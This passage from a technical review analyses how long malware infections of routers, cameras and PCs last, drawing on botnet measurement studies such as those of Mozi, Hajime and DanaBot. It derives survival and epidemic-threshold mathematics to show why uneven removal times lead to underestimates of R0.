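Laboratory tests suggest that repeated infection is a serious possibility. Researchers infected seven devices with Mirai, and a restart stopped the malware on all of them. When they reconnected the devices to the internet, six were reinfected after an average of 2 to 47 minutes, depending on the device. The seventh, a camera, blocked logins for half an hour after each wrong password and stayed clean for the 48 hours of the test.

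By contrast, only five of the 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the experiment reappeared in the infection data over the following five months. Customers who had received instructions may have stayed clean because they changed their passwords or router settings, but most of those who received no warning also stayed clean for at least three weeks. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation.

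### Mozi after the kill switch

Mozi appeared in September 2019 and infects routers, video recorders and similar devices. Every infected device stores a copy of the malware and can pass it on, so Mozi can spread without a central server. In late 2023 someone sent the botnet a kill switch, an update that replaced Mozi with a program that stopped its network activity. Mozi's authors or the Chinese authorities may have been responsible. Many observers described the shutdown as a complete takedown.

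*MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, 2026) shows that it was not. The study found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025, compared with about 17,000 in 2022. It used a few thousand monitored internet addresses that accept connections and record the attacks that follow. It also used a scraper, which repeatedly requested lists of other nodes from Mozi nodes (infected devices in the peer-to-peer network).

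The total stayed fairly stable during the study, which suggests that new infections were replacing those that ended. Yet nobody seemed to be maintaining the botnet. The researchers found no new versions of the malware or new commands, and the most recent security hole it exploited dated from 2022. In Pakistan, the number of attacking addresses at one provider rose from 4 to 1,014 after early September 2025. The researchers suspect that someone had connected old, vulnerable devices there.

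The study measured a node's lifetime as the time between the first and last appearance of its identifier. The mean was 48.8 hours and the median 10.4. If nodes were removed at a constant rate, a mean of 48.8 hours would give a median of 33.8, so short lifetimes were far more common than a constant rate predicts. Very long lifetimes were also far more common. At a constant rate with this mean, probably none of the roughly 350,000 nodes in the scraper's data would have lasted more than a month, but 83 were present throughout the scraper's run of nearly four months.

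These figures can change greatly depending on which lifetimes are included. Elsewhere in the paper, Mohammed and colleagues compare the machines that offer Mozi for download with those of another botnet. After discarding lifetimes of zero, which belong to machines seen only once, they report a mean of 8.7 days and a median of 11 days. The median is higher than the mean, the opposite of the pattern among nodes.

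### What a Mozi lifetime measures

A Mozi node's measured lifetime may differ from the time it takes to remove the infection. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023) explain in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* that Mozi, unlike Mirai, copies itself into folders whose programs the device runs at startup. This lets it survive a restart, but it then generates a new identifier, as if it had just infected the device. A router that restarts every day and stays infected for a year would appear in the data as 365 nodes with lifetimes of about a day.

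A lifetime is therefore one episode, which ends when the device restarts, loses the infection or can no longer be observed. The 83 longest-lived nodes belonged to devices that apparently stayed infected without restarting for nearly four months. Other devices could have been infected just as long under a series of identifiers.

Böck and colleagues had already found signs of this between July 2022 and February 2023. On an average day, 47% of Mozi's identifiers were new, yet the size of the botnet hardly changed. They concluded that restarts caused most of the apparent arrivals and departures. Mozi's mean lifetime was 41.1 hours and its median was 7.3 hours, close to the figures after the kill switch. Uneven lifetimes therefore appear in both studies, but both sets of figures combine restarts with removals. The customer records from the two internet providers are better evidence of uneven removal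 times.

Identifiers can also make lifetimes look too long. Mozi generates them partly from the device's clock and the numbers of its running processes, so two devices of the same model can produce the same identifier after a restart. If one disappears and the other appears later, they look like a single long-lived node. Böck and colleagues reduced this error by combining each identifier with the network it came from and excluding any identifier that was active at two addresses at once. Mohammed and colleagues found that most identifiers in their data belonged to only one address. This makes the error less likely but does not rule it out for the rare nodes that seem to last for months.

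### The longest-lived Mozi nodes

The 83 persistent nodes made up 0.02% of the Mozi network, but 71% of all other nodes had at least one of them in their peer lists at some point. Each node keeps a list of 128 others and retains those that answer its messages, so a node that stays online accumulates places on other nodes' lists. Those nodes then pass its address on to new nodes. Mohammed and colleagues argue that removing the persistent nodes could disrupt the network.

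They also identified a wider group of 710 "supernodes", which appeared in peer lists more than 5,000 times, and which 97% of nodes had listed at least once. They report a mean lifetime of 13 days for this group. But 83 nodes lasting nearly four months would alone bring the average for 710 nodes to about 13 days, so either the other 627 were very short-lived or the researchers measured lifetime differently for the two figures. Being well connected is therefore not a reliable sign of a long lifetime.

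The peer lists also do not show who infects whom, because Mozi devices use them to exchange commands and settings but find new victims by scanning the internet. A persistent node may cause more infections because it has more time to scan, but being central in the peer network does not in itself lead to more infections. An epidemic model of Mozi should therefore not use the peer lists as its network of possible infections.

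### Hajime, DanaBot and older PC infections

Hajime is another peer-to-peer botnet of household devices. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues tracked each bot by the public key it generates and found a median lifetime of about five hours (*Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, 2019). A device gets a new key when it is reinfected after a restart or installs a new version of Hajime's main program, so these lifetimes also measure episodes.

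To avoid counting updates as removals, Herwig and colleagues examined two ten-day periods in which no new version of Hajime appeared. The median lifetimes were 5.6 and 6.9 hours, and 18% and 24% of the bots lasted longer than a day. With the same medians and a constant removal rate, only 5% and 9% would have lasted that long. In later data from Böck and colleagues, Hajime's mean lifetime was 96.7 hours and its median was 5.6 hours, whereas a constant rate with that mean would give a median of 67 hours. The lengths of Hajime's episodes are therefore even more uneven than those of Mozi's.

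Black Lotus Labs' *Inside DanaBot’s infrastructure* (2025) measures infections by DanaBot, a program that steals data, through victims' contact with control servers. It reports that half of the victims made contact on only one day and that 75% of infections lasted less than three days. The researchers think the attackers quickly took what they wanted and then moved on, sometimes by installing other malware. If so, the end of contact does not mean that anyone cleaned the computer. Some victims connected through the anonymity network Tor, which hid them from the researchers.

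The DanaBot figures fit a constant removal rate. If a quarter of infections remain after three days, a constant rate gives a median of 1.5 days, which is hard to distinguish from "a single day" when the data are in whole days. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals move deeper into networks, hiding in edge infrastructure* repeats the DanaBot figures. It also gives an average of 17 days for the lowest tier of devices in another botnet, Raptor Train, but an average alone does not determine the shape of the distribution.

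Trend Micro published much longer durations in 2009, based on about 100 million IP addresses. CircleID's *Computers remain infected far longer than suggested* quotes the company as finding that half were infected for at least 300 days and 80% for at least a month. This makes 300 days the median, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Compromised machines stay compromised* quotes a Trend Micro adviser who called it an average. With a constant removal rate and a median of 300 days, 93% of infections would last at least a month, so the data contain more short infections than a constant rate predicts. The adviser also described a peak at around 13 months, which neither a constant rate nor a steadily falling one would produce.

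These figures are weak evidence about single infections because they were measured per address, as in the Conficker logs. The Register's *Malware lingers months on infected PCs* describes the addresses as "infected (or repeatedly infected)". Several infections at one address can therefore be counted as one, while a single infection is counted as several if the identifier changes at every restart. Trend Micro's median is more than a thousand times Hajime's, but this does not mean that infections lasted a thousand times longer on PCs in 2009 than on household devices in 2018.

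## Telling a heavy tail from a mixture of fast and slow hosts

On the Dutch network, QSnatch infections ended at a much higher rate in their first week than later, and removal was even more uneven for the Windows infections. The removal rate may fall with age because each infection becomes harder to remove the longer it lasts, or because the easily cleaned hosts drop out first and leave the difficult ones. In the first case, defenders benefit from reaching every host early, but in the second they should focus on the hosts that are slow to be cleaned, whatever the age of their infections.

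### Two causes of a falling removal rate

An infection could become harder to remove as it ages because the host's owner keeps putting off cleaning it up, or because attackers use the time to install more malware. Malware that turns off updates as soon as it arrives lowers the removal rate from the first day but does not make it fall further with age.

Delays in updating web browsers show how postponement might work. In *Quantification of deviations from rationality with heavy-tails in human dynamics*, Maillart, Sornette and colleagues (2010) used more than three years of Google's server logs to measure how quickly people abandoned 44 outdated browser versions. They modeled an update as a low-priority task in a queue. If a person completes tasks faster than new ones arrive, the chance that the update is still waiting eventually falls exponentially. If the two speeds are equal, it falls as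 t^(−1/2), so the rate of updating is 1/(2t), which declines over time. If new tasks arrive faster, some updates never happen. The researchers then averaged over people with different workloads, so the overall rate in their model can fall both because individual rates fall and because people differ.

Use of Firefox 1.5.0.8 declined almost exponentially, while use of Firefox 3.0.3 followed the t^(−1/2) curve. Use of Safari 2 declined more slowly and then began to level off, which suggests that some users never updated. The logs fit the queueing model, but they record only the share of all users on each version, so they don't show that any one person became less likely to update.

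Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, explain the other cause, which they call selection. In their example, the rate at which former prisoners reoffend falls with time since release. Each person's risk could still be constant if some have reformed and others have not, because those at high risk return to prison first, leaving mostly people at low risk.

The same thing happens in an illustrative population of infected hosts, which the later calculations also use. For 90% of hosts the removal rate is 1 per day, and for the other 10% it is 0.01 per day. New infections strike the two groups in proportion to their size. The survival function is:

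S(t) = 0.9e^(−t) + 0.1e^(−0.01t)

The median removal time is 0.81 days and the mean is 10.9 days, of which the slow hosts contribute 10. If p(t) is the share of slow hosts among the infections that reach age t, the removal rate for the whole population is:

h(t) = [1 − p(t)] × 1 + p(t) × 0.01

| Age in days | Infections still present | Slow hosts among them | Removal rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
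| 0 | 100% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 43% | 23% | 0.77 |
| 3 | 14% | 68% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 9.1% | over 99.9% | 0.010 |

The population's removal rate falls by a factor of almost 90 in ten days, although no host's rate changes. Selection can even hide a rise in individual rates. Vaupel and Yashin combine a group with a high, constant rate and a group whose rate starts low and rises steadily. The combined rate falls at first, so a short study would find only a decline. This could happen with malware if computers become more likely to break down and leave the network as they age.

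### How a spread of rates produces a power law

Real hosts probably have many different removal rates instead of two. If f(λ) is the probability density of the rate λ across newly infected hosts, the survival function is the average of their exponential curves:

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) f(λ) dλ

Suppose the rates follow a gamma distribution with mean m. Let v be the squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance of the rates divided by m². The distribution then has shape k = 1/v and scale θ = vm, and its density is:

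f(λ) = λ^(k−1) e^(−λ/θ) / (Γ(k)θᵏ)

Here Γ(k) is the gamma function, which makes the total probability 1. Putting this density into the average gives:

S(t) = [1/(Γ(k)θᵏ)] ∫₀^∞ λ^(k−1) e^(−λ(t + 1/θ)) dλ

The integral equals Γ(k)(t + 1/θ)^(−k). The gamma functions cancel, leaving (1 + θt)^(−k), or:

S(t) = (1 + vmt)^(−1/v)

*Robust Inference for Univariate Proportional Hazards Frailty Regression Models* gives the same formula for a mean rate of 1. For large t, S(t) is proportional to t^(−1/v), which is a power law. The population's removal rate is m/(1 + vmt), so it starts at m and falls towards zero.

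The mean removal time is then:

mean = 1/[m(1 − v)] if v < 1, and infinite if v ≥ 1

In the heavy-tailed office example, m was 0.2 per day and v was 0.5, which gives the mean infection time of 10 days. As v approaches 1, this mean grows without limit. A host with rate λ stays infected for 1/λ days on average, and once v reaches 1, so many hosts have rates near zero that the average of 1/λ diverges.

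No real infection lasts forever, because computers eventually break or go out of use. When the formula gives an infinite mean, the measured mean depends on how long researchers keep watching. If m is 1 per day and v is 2, the average time infected is 26 days when counted up to one year, but 84 days when counted up to ten years.

By contrast, a mixture of a few groups has a finite mean if every group has a removal rate above zero, because its far tail is exponential. In the 90/10 example, S(t) is practically 0.1e^(−0.01t) after day 10.

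The mean and variance of the removal rates do not determine the tail of the removal times. In the 90/10 example, the mean rate is 0.901 per day and v is 0.109. The mean removal time is 10.9 days, and 9.1% of infections remain after ten days. A gamma distribution of rates with the same mean and v gives a mean removal time of only 1.2 days and leaves 0.2% of infections after ten days. In the example, the few hosts with very low rates account for most of the mean removal time, so data on typical hosts give little information about that mean.

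### Fitting the tail

A useful first step is to plot the logarithm of the Kaplan-Meier curve against time. A constant removal rate gives a straight line. A mixture of constant rates gives a curve that flattens and then becomes straight, with the slope of the slowest group. In the 90/10 example, the line after day 10 has a slope of −0.01. Extended back to day 0, it reaches 10%, the share of slow hosts. A heavy-tailed curve keeps flattening. If it follows a power law, it becomes straight when time is also on a logarithmic scale.

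The next step is to fit several formulas. The Weibull survival function is exp[−(t/b)ᶜ], where b sets the time scale and c the shape. The removal rate is constant if c = 1. If c is below 1, the rate falls with age, and the tail is heavier than an exponential but lighter than a power law. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve. Its tail is also heavy, but its removal rate rises before it falls.

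Each formula has parameters to estimate, and the usual choice is the values with the highest likelihood, meaning those that make the observed durations most probable. Vaupel and Yashin give the likelihood for a two-group mixture with censoring, and the same expression works for the other formulas:

L = product of h(tᵢ)^(dᵢ) S(tᵢ) over all infections i

Here tᵢ is how long infection i was observed, and dᵢ is 1 if the infection ended and 0 if it was censored. A censored infection contributes only the probability of lasting at least tᵢ.

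Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a procedure for testing a power law. They describe it by the density, which is proportional to t^(−α) above some minimum duration t_min. The survival function then falls as t^(−(α−1)), and the mean is infinite if α is 2 or less. For n complete durations above the minimum, the estimate is:

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(tᵢ/t_min)

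With censored infections, the likelihood above gives the same formula, except that n counts only the infections that ended, while the sum includes all infections. To choose t_min, Clauset and colleagues try different values and keep the one whose fitted curve is closest to the data. They found this works well with about 1,000 or more observations above t_min.

They then generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and calculate the fraction that lie further from their own best fits than the real data do from theirs. If this fraction is 10% or less, they reject the power law. Otherwise they compare it with alternatives such as the lognormal, using the ratio of the likelihoods and testing whether chance could explain the difference. A model with enough parameters will nearly always fit better, so a better fit alone is not enough reason to prefer a mixture of many groups.

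Small samples are often not enough to distinguish a heavy tail from a mixture of fast and slow hosts. When Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all three looked roughly straight on logarithmic scales, and on average their test did not reject a power law for any of them. In a dispute about the timing of human activity, *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"* also accepts that, with limited data, a lognormal may appear to fit some people's behaviour as well as a power law.

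Short follow-up is a separate problem, because two curves can agree until the study ends and differ greatly afterwards. The table compares the power law S(t) = 1/(1 + t) with a mixture in which 62% of hosts have a removal rate of 1.3 per day, 32% have 0.2 and 6% have 0.02.

| Age in days | Power law | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% |
| 3 | 25% | 24% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 3.4% |
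| 90 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 365 | 0.27% | 0.004% |

The curves are never more than two percentage points apart, but the mean removal time is about 5 days for the mixture and infinite for the power law. In a study of 1,000 infections, about three would remain after a year under the power law, and almost certainly none under the mixture. Finding none would still be weak evidence against the power law, because it would happen about 6% of the time even if the power law were correct. Clauset and colleagues warn that formulas that fit the observed range equally well can lead to enormously different conclusions about rare, extreme cases.

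There is some evidence that a related quantity, the time software vulnerabilities stay open, follows a power law. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reports heavy-tailed times with exponents between 2 and 3. If these are exponents of the probability density, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. Infection times may have a different tail, because cleaning a host can end an infection without closing the vulnerability that let it in.

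### Why single durations cannot reveal the cause

A longer study with more infections can determine the shape of the curve, but not its cause. If all hosts were identical and each infection's removal rate fell with age exactly as in the 90/10 table, the survival function would be the same as for the mixture of fast and slow hosts. So if each host contributes one infection and nothing else is known about it, any set of durations has the same probability under both explanations.

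A Weibull shape below 1 is therefore not evidence that individual infections become harder to remove. *Robust Inference for Univariate Proportional Hazards Frailty Regression Models* includes the positive stable distribution, which produces exactly such a Weibull curve when constant rates vary according to it. More generally, *Modeling Losses with the Mixed Exponential Distribution* cites a 1928 theorem by Bernstein, which implies that a mixture of constant rates can reproduce any survival function whose successive derivatives alternate in sign. Such functions include power laws of the form derived above.

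The lognormal distribution does not meet this condition, but *An Algorithm for Fitting Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Generalized Hyperexponentials* reports very good fits to it with a combination of exponential curves. Such combinations are more flexible than ordinary mixtures because some of the weights can be negative.

Single durations can rule out a mixture of hosts with constant removal rates. In such a mixture, the population's removal rate can only fall or stay level, so if it clearly rises at some age, at least some hosts must have changing rates. Such a change occurred when some QSnatch customers cleaned their devices soon after a warning.

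Economists face the same problem when people become less likely to find a job the longer they are unemployed. Long unemployment may reduce a person's chances, or the people who find work easily may leave first. In *The Composition of Wage Differentials between Migrants and Natives* (2013), a Weibull model suggested that the chance of leaving unemployment depended on how long a person had been unemployed. Once the model allowed for unobserved differences between people, its shape parameter no longer differed significantly from 1, the value at which the chance stays constant over time. The durations alone could not have produced this result, which also relies on assumptions about how the differences are distributed and how they combine with the effect of time.

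### Using repeated infections and host characteristics

Repeated infections of the same host provide the information needed to tell whether a heavy tail arises within individual hosts or from differences between them. *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* makes a similar point about human activity, where long records of single people can distinguish the two explanations but pooled records cannot.

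In the 90/10 example, 14% of first infections last more than three days. A host whose first infection lasts that long is probably slow, and its next infection has a 68% chance of lasting more than three days. If all hosts were identical and the length of each infection did not depend on earlier ones, the chance would still be 14%. A strong correlation between the lengths of a host's infections is therefore evidence that hosts differ.

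A lack of correlation is harder to interpret. The removal rate might depend on something that varies between infections, such as the version of the malware. The infections would then be a mixture of fast and slow ones, although no host was consistently slow. Cleaning may also change a host, for example if its owner replaces a weak password. In a short study, slow hosts will rarely clear one infection and catch another, so the hosts with repeated infections will be mostly fast ones.

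A few infections per host may not be enough to tell a heavy tail from a mixture of fast and slow hosts. In *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data*, Balan and Putter (2019) simulated individuals who had no hidden differences, but for whom the effect of a known characteristic changed over time. With few events per individual, a standard test often found hidden differences. This error became more common as the total sample grew and less common with more events per individual. For malware, ten infections on each of 100 hosts could therefore be more informative than one infection on each of 1,000.

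Grouping hosts by known characteristics, such as device type, can also help distinguish the two explanations. If removal rates differ between device types but stay constant over time within each type, selection explains the decline in the overall rate. If the rate still falls within each type, either infections become harder to remove or hosts of the same type differ in other ways. In the European quarantine experiment, about half of the infected cameras and video recorders were still infected after 14 days, compared with a fifth of the routers and storage devices, but differences between device types were not statistically significant. Böck and colleagues found much longer bot lifetimes on one provider's network than on the others they compared, though these lifetimes also depend on restarts.

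Events during an infection can be more useful than fixed characteristics for telling a heavy tail from a mixture. *The Informativeness of Estimation Moments* (2019) examines a simulated model that combines hidden differences with a Weibull removal rate, and finds that a factor that changed over time helped estimate the Weibull shape but a fixed factor did not. *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (2023) separates the two causes in unemployment data by using differences in how much notice workers received before a layoff.

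An internet provider could run a similar test by doubling the removal rates of a random half of newly infected hosts for the first day only. In the 90/10 example, slow hosts would make up 45% of the remaining infections in the treated half after that day, and 23% in the other half. The removal rate would then be 0.56 per day in the treated half and 0.77 in the other. If all hosts shared the same age-dependent rate, it would be 0.77 in both halves. The test works only if the intervention removes more fast hosts than slow ones and has no lasting effect on those that remain infected.

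The randomly delayed QSnatch warnings in the study by Rodriguez and colleagues came close to such an experiment, but the provider kept sending reminders, so its influence continued after the first warning.

### How tracking errors change the curve

A host can appear slow to remove malware because repeated infections were recorded as one. Suppose every infection has a removal rate of 1 per day, but on 10% of hosts the malware returns almost immediately after 99 of every 100 removals. A researcher who measures from the first sighting to the last and misses the gaps will record an average of 100 successive infections as one. These hosts will appear to have a removal rate of 0.01 per day, and the survival curve will be exactly that of the 90/10 example. The remedy would be to prevent reinfection, since faster removal would help little if the malware returned within minutes.

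When a host's identifier changes, one long infection is recorded as several shorter ones. If each host in the true population of 90% fast and 10% slow hosts gets a new identifier every ten days on average, a slow host's infection appears as an average of 11 shorter ones, while most fast hosts still appear only once. The mean apparent duration falls from 10.9 to 5.2 days. The median rises from 0.81 to 1.8 days because pieces of long infections now make up more than half of the records. If identifiers change at a constant rate, the changes also hide any heavy tail, because the chance that a host keeps the same identifier falls exponentially with time.

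Internet addresses can cause both errors. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) cites earlier research that found address changes began to distort machine counts when the counting period exceeded 24 hours.

Even with a stable customer number or device identifier, researchers must decide how long a host can go unseen before its next appearance counts as a new infection. Repeating the analysis with limits of a day, a week and a month shows how much the apparent tail depends on that choice. If the slow group disappears with the shortest limit, it may consist of repeated infections, or of long infections that the sensors sometimes missed. Checking some of the devices directly during the gaps would show which.

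## Calculating the threshold when any host can infect any other

If any host can infect any other, and every infected host spreads the malware at the same constant rate β, then R0 is β times the mean removal time, whatever the shape of the survival function. The threshold can therefore be the same whether long infections come from hosts with low removal rates or from a removal rate that falls as an infection ages, even though a set of durations cannot distinguish the two. However, several common ways of estimating the mean give far too low a value when removal is uneven.

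### Why only the mean counts

Consider one infection at a time when nearly all other hosts are susceptible. The chance that it is still present at age t is S(t), so on average it causes βS(t)dt new infections between ages t and t + dt. Adding these up over all ages gives:

R0 = β ∫₀^∞ S(t) dt = βE[T]

Here T is the removal time and E[T] its mean, which equals the area under the survival function.

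In the example with 90% fast hosts (removal rate 1 per day) and 10% slow hosts (0.01 per day), suppose β is 0.5 per day. A fast host infects 0.5 others on average and a slow host infects 50. R0 is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.45, which equals β times the mean removal time of 10.9 days. If every host had the same constant removal rate of 1/10.9 per day, R0 would also be 5.45.

Britton and Lindenstrand (2008), in *Epidemic modelling*, give the same formula and extend it to infectiousness that changes during an infection. R0 is then the expected total infectiousness over an infection. If hosts that take longer to remove the malware also spread it at a different rate, as may happen with AI replicators, multiplying the average infection rate by the mean removal time no longer gives R0.

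The derivation above holds when each infected host has its own removal time and infects others at a constant rate. *Large deviations in non-Markovian stochastic epidemics* (Shmunik and Assaf, 2025) finds a different threshold in a well-mixed SIS model where the whole population shares one clock for the next infection and another for the next recovery, which Shmunik and Assaf call an oversimplification. In that model, malware with β/γ below 1 can persist if the times between infections are more variable than under an exponential distribution. When these times follow a gamma distribution with shape 0.5, the threshold falls to β/γ = 0.67.

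More detailed models can also depart slightly from the formula. *A model with exposure in the epidemiological sense. Part 1* (2026) compares an exponential infectious period with one made up of 20 successive stages, which varies much less. Switching to 20 stages raised R0 by only 2.5% but raised the peak number of infections by 227%. Even a small change in R0 can matter near the threshold. When one parameter of that model was halved, R0 was below 1 with fewer than four stages and at least 1 with four or more. The mean removal time is also not enough to calculate the threshold when each host has only a limited number of contacts. More variable removal times then reduce the chance of infecting any one contact, as Taitelbaum and Assaf (2026) show in *Extreme outbreaks in non-Markovian epidemics on complex networks*.

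### Why averaging the rates underestimates R0

If removal rates differ between hosts, the mean removal time is E[1/γ], because a host with rate γ stays infected for 1/γ days on average. A modeller might instead average the rates and use the result as γ, but this gives an incorrect mean of 1/E[γ].

E[1/γ] is never smaller than 1/E[γ]. To prove this, write m for E[γ]. For any positive γ:

1/γ − (2/m − γ/m²) = (γ − m)²/(γm²) ≥ 0

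The average of 2/m − γ/m² over all hosts is 2/m − 1/m = 1/m. The average of 1/γ is therefore at least 1/m, and the two are equal only if all hosts have the same rate.

Using the average rate m underestimates the mean removal time, in days, by the average of (γ − m)²/(γm²). In the 90/10 example, the average rate is 0.901 per day, which gives a mean removal time of 1.1 days instead of 10.9. Slow hosts account for more than 99% of this error. With β = 0.5, the average rate gives an R0 of 0.55, so the model predicts that the malware will die out, although the true R0 is 5.45.

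Ferraz de Arruda, Petri and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the distribution of recovery rates on disease spreading*, found the same kind of error in simulations of an SIS model. They used a random network of 100,000 hosts with about ten neighbours each and recovery rates that varied around an average of 1. The standard formula for equal rates puts the critical infection rate at about 0.1 per neighbour, but the simulated infection could persist at lower values, and the threshold moved towards zero as the recovery rates became more variable. Their corrected formula uses the largest eigenvalue of a matrix in which each contact of host i is divided by that host's recovery rate γ. If every host is in contact with every other, this eigenvalue is the sum of 1/γ over all hosts, which again makes R0 proportional to E[1/γ].

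### Medians and short studies

Estimates based on medians or on the first days of infection have the same problem. The table shows what a modeller would conclude from different measurements of the 90/10 example, with β known to be 0.5 per day. To fit a constant rate to the first days of each infection, the modeller divides the number of removals by the total time hosts spent infected during those days. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate if the modeller treats infections that outlast those days as censored.

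| Measurement used | Supposed mean in days | Supposed R0 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, used as if it were the mean | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Average of the hosts' removal rates | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| Constant rate that matches the median | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| Constant rate fitted to the first 3 days | 1.3 | 0.67 |
| Constant rate fitted to the first 30 days | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Constant rate fitted to the first year | 10.7 | 5.3 |
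| True mean | 10.9 | 5.45 |

A study that follows each infection for 30 days correctly concludes that the malware can persist, but it estimates R0 at 1.9, about a third of the true value. Based on that estimate, defenders would have to cut the mean removal time by 47% to bring R0 down to 1, when they actually need to cut it by 82%.

Such estimates are too low whenever the removal rate falls with an infection's age, whether or not hosts differ. A constant rate fitted up to age t is an average of the rates at younger ages, so it is higher than the rate at t. Infections that last beyond t are removed at still lower rates, so the fitted model underestimates how long they last.

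A similar argument shows that if the removal rate falls with age, the median removal time is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, times the mean. Let H(t) = −ln S(t), the removal rate added up to age t. For any continuous distribution, the average of H(T) over all infections is 1. When the removal rate falls with age, H grows more and more slowly, so H(E[T]) is at least 1 and H at ln 2 times the mean is at least ln 2. At least half of all infections have therefore ended by that age. At a constant rate the median is exactly ln 2 times the mean, so a constant rate chosen to match an earlier median implies too short a mean.

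On the Dutch network, Mirai infections lasted a median of 1 day and a mean of 19 days. A constant removal rate that matched the median would imply a mean of 1.4 days, so R0 would be about 13 times too small. The factor is approximate because the durations are in whole days.

When the number of infections is steady, dividing the number of removals per day by the number of infected hosts gives 1/E[T], which yields the correct mean removal time. In the 90/10 example, slow hosts make up 92% of the infections present on an average day, so the average removal rate among them all is 0.092 per day, or 1/10.9. The average of 0.901 is taken over newly infected hosts, of which only 10% are slow. If the number of infections is growing, recent infections are overrepresented and removal looks faster than it is.

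### The chance that one introduction dies out

Even when R0 is above 1, the chance that malware dies out after reaching a single host depends strongly on the shape of the removal-time distribution. *Impact of the infectious period on epidemics* shows this with an extreme case in which nearly all infections end immediately and a very few last an enormously long time. The chance of an outbreak can then be made arbitrarily small without changing the mean removal time.

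Let q be the probability that the malware dies out after infecting one host in a large susceptible population. If that host stays infected for a time T, the number of hosts it infects follows a Poisson distribution with mean βT. Each of those infections independently fails to start a lasting outbreak with probability q. The probability that they all fail is:

Σₖ e^(−βT) (βT)ᵏ qᵏ/k! = e^(−β(1−q)T)

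Averaging over the possible values of T gives the equation for q:

q = E[e^(−β(1−q)T)]

One solution is always q = 1. If R0 is above 1 there is also a smaller solution, which is the correct one.

At a constant removal rate γ, the average on the right is γ/(γ + β(1 − q)), and the smaller solution is q = γ/β = 1/R0. *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* (2020) notes that modellers often use 1/R0 as an approximation for the extinction probability. For an R0 of 5.45 it gives 0.18. In the 90/10 example the equation is:

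q = 0.9/(1 + 0.5(1 − q)) + 0.1 × 0.01/(0.01 + 0.5(1 − q))

The equation's smaller solution is 0.85, so the malware dies out with probability 0.85, more than four times the probability given by the approximation. About 60% of newly infected hosts infect nobody, compared with 16% under a constant removal rate with the same mean removal time.

The chance that the malware dies out also depends on the type of the first host. It is 0.93 if that host is fast and 0.12 if it is slow. A defender who does not know the host's type can infer something about it from the age of the infection. After three days, 68% of the remaining infections are on slow hosts, and the average chance of extinction across all remaining infections is 0.37, counting only the infections each has yet to cause. After ten days, the average is 0.12 because practically all the remaining infections are on slow hosts.

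Repeated introductions reduce the effect of the shape of the removal-time distribution. If k separate hosts catch the malware from outside, the probability that every introduction dies out is qᵏ, which is 0.19 for ten hosts in the 90/10 example. A low chance of success per introduction therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can try many times.

Britton and Lindenstrand compared infectious periods that varied by different amounts. With an R0 of 3, the chance of a large outbreak was 94% when all infections lasted equally long and 67% when their durations were exponentially distributed. Halving R0 to 1.5 while keeping the durations equal reduced the chance to 58%.

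The effect goes in the same direction for every mixture of constant removal rates. *Impact of the infectious period on epidemics* compares two distributions with the same mean and calls one more variable if it gives at least as large an average for every convex (upward-curving) function. It proves that, when hosts make contacts at a constant rate, a more variable infectious period can never increase the chance that the infection reaches a given group of hosts by a given time. A mixture of constant removal rates is more variable in this sense than a single constant rate with the same mean removal time.

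### How fast the malware spreads at first

If the malware does take off, the number of new infections per day, b(t), grows exponentially while most hosts are still susceptible. The infections that began a days ago numbered b(t − a) per day, and a share S(a) of them are still present. Each of these causes β new infections per day, so:

b(t) = β ∫₀^∞ b(t − a)S(a) da

If b(t) grows in proportion to e^(rt), then b(t − a) = b(t)e^(−ra). Dividing both sides by b(t) gives an equation for the growth rate r:

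1 = β ∫₀^∞ e^(−ra) S(a) da

This is a form of the Lotka–Euler equation, which demographers use to calculate population growth from births and deaths. For a constant removal rate the integral is 1/(r + γ), which gives the familiar r = β − γ. With a mean of 10.9 days and β = 0.5, r is 0.41 per day. In the 90/10 example the equation becomes:

0.5 × [0.9/(1 + r) + 0.1/(0.01 + r)] = 1

The solution is 0.076 per day.

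The growth rate and the extinction probability are closely related. An infection that lasts T days contributes (1 − e^(−rT))/r to the integral, so the growth equation can also be written as:

E[e^(−rT)] = 1 − r/β

Replacing r with β(1 − q) turns this into the equation for q, so r = β(1 − q). Malware that is less likely to survive its introduction therefore also grows more slowly if it does survive. This relation depends on hosts being constantly infectious from the moment of infection. A delay before a host starts to spread the malware would change r but not q.

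| Removal times, all with a mean of 10.9 days | R0 | One introduction dies out | Growth rate per day | Doubling time in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5.45 | 0.4% | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Constant rate | 5.45 | 18% | 0.41 | 1.7 |
| 90% fast, 10% slow | 5.45 | 85% | 0.076 | 9.1 |

Growth is slower with uneven removal because many of the new infections come late. Britton and Lindenstrand illustrate this by comparing two infections that last two days each with one that lasts one day and another that lasts three. Both pairs total four days of infection, but on the second day two hosts are spreading the infection in the first pair and only one in the second. The new infections that the three-day infection causes on its third day have less time to spread further.

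An outbreak that grows slowly can still infect almost every host. Under the SIR model, if an outbreak takes off among hosts that are nearly all susceptible, the share ρ that eventually becomes infected satisfies 1 − ρ = e^(−R0ρ). All three rows of the table have an R0 of 5.45, so ρ is 99.6% in each. Early growth can also fail to predict final size when hosts differ in susceptibility. In simulations reported in *Initial growth rates of malware epidemics fail to predict their reach*, the most susceptible computers were infected first, and the later fall in infections was not correlated with the initial growth rate.

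### Estimating R0 from early growth

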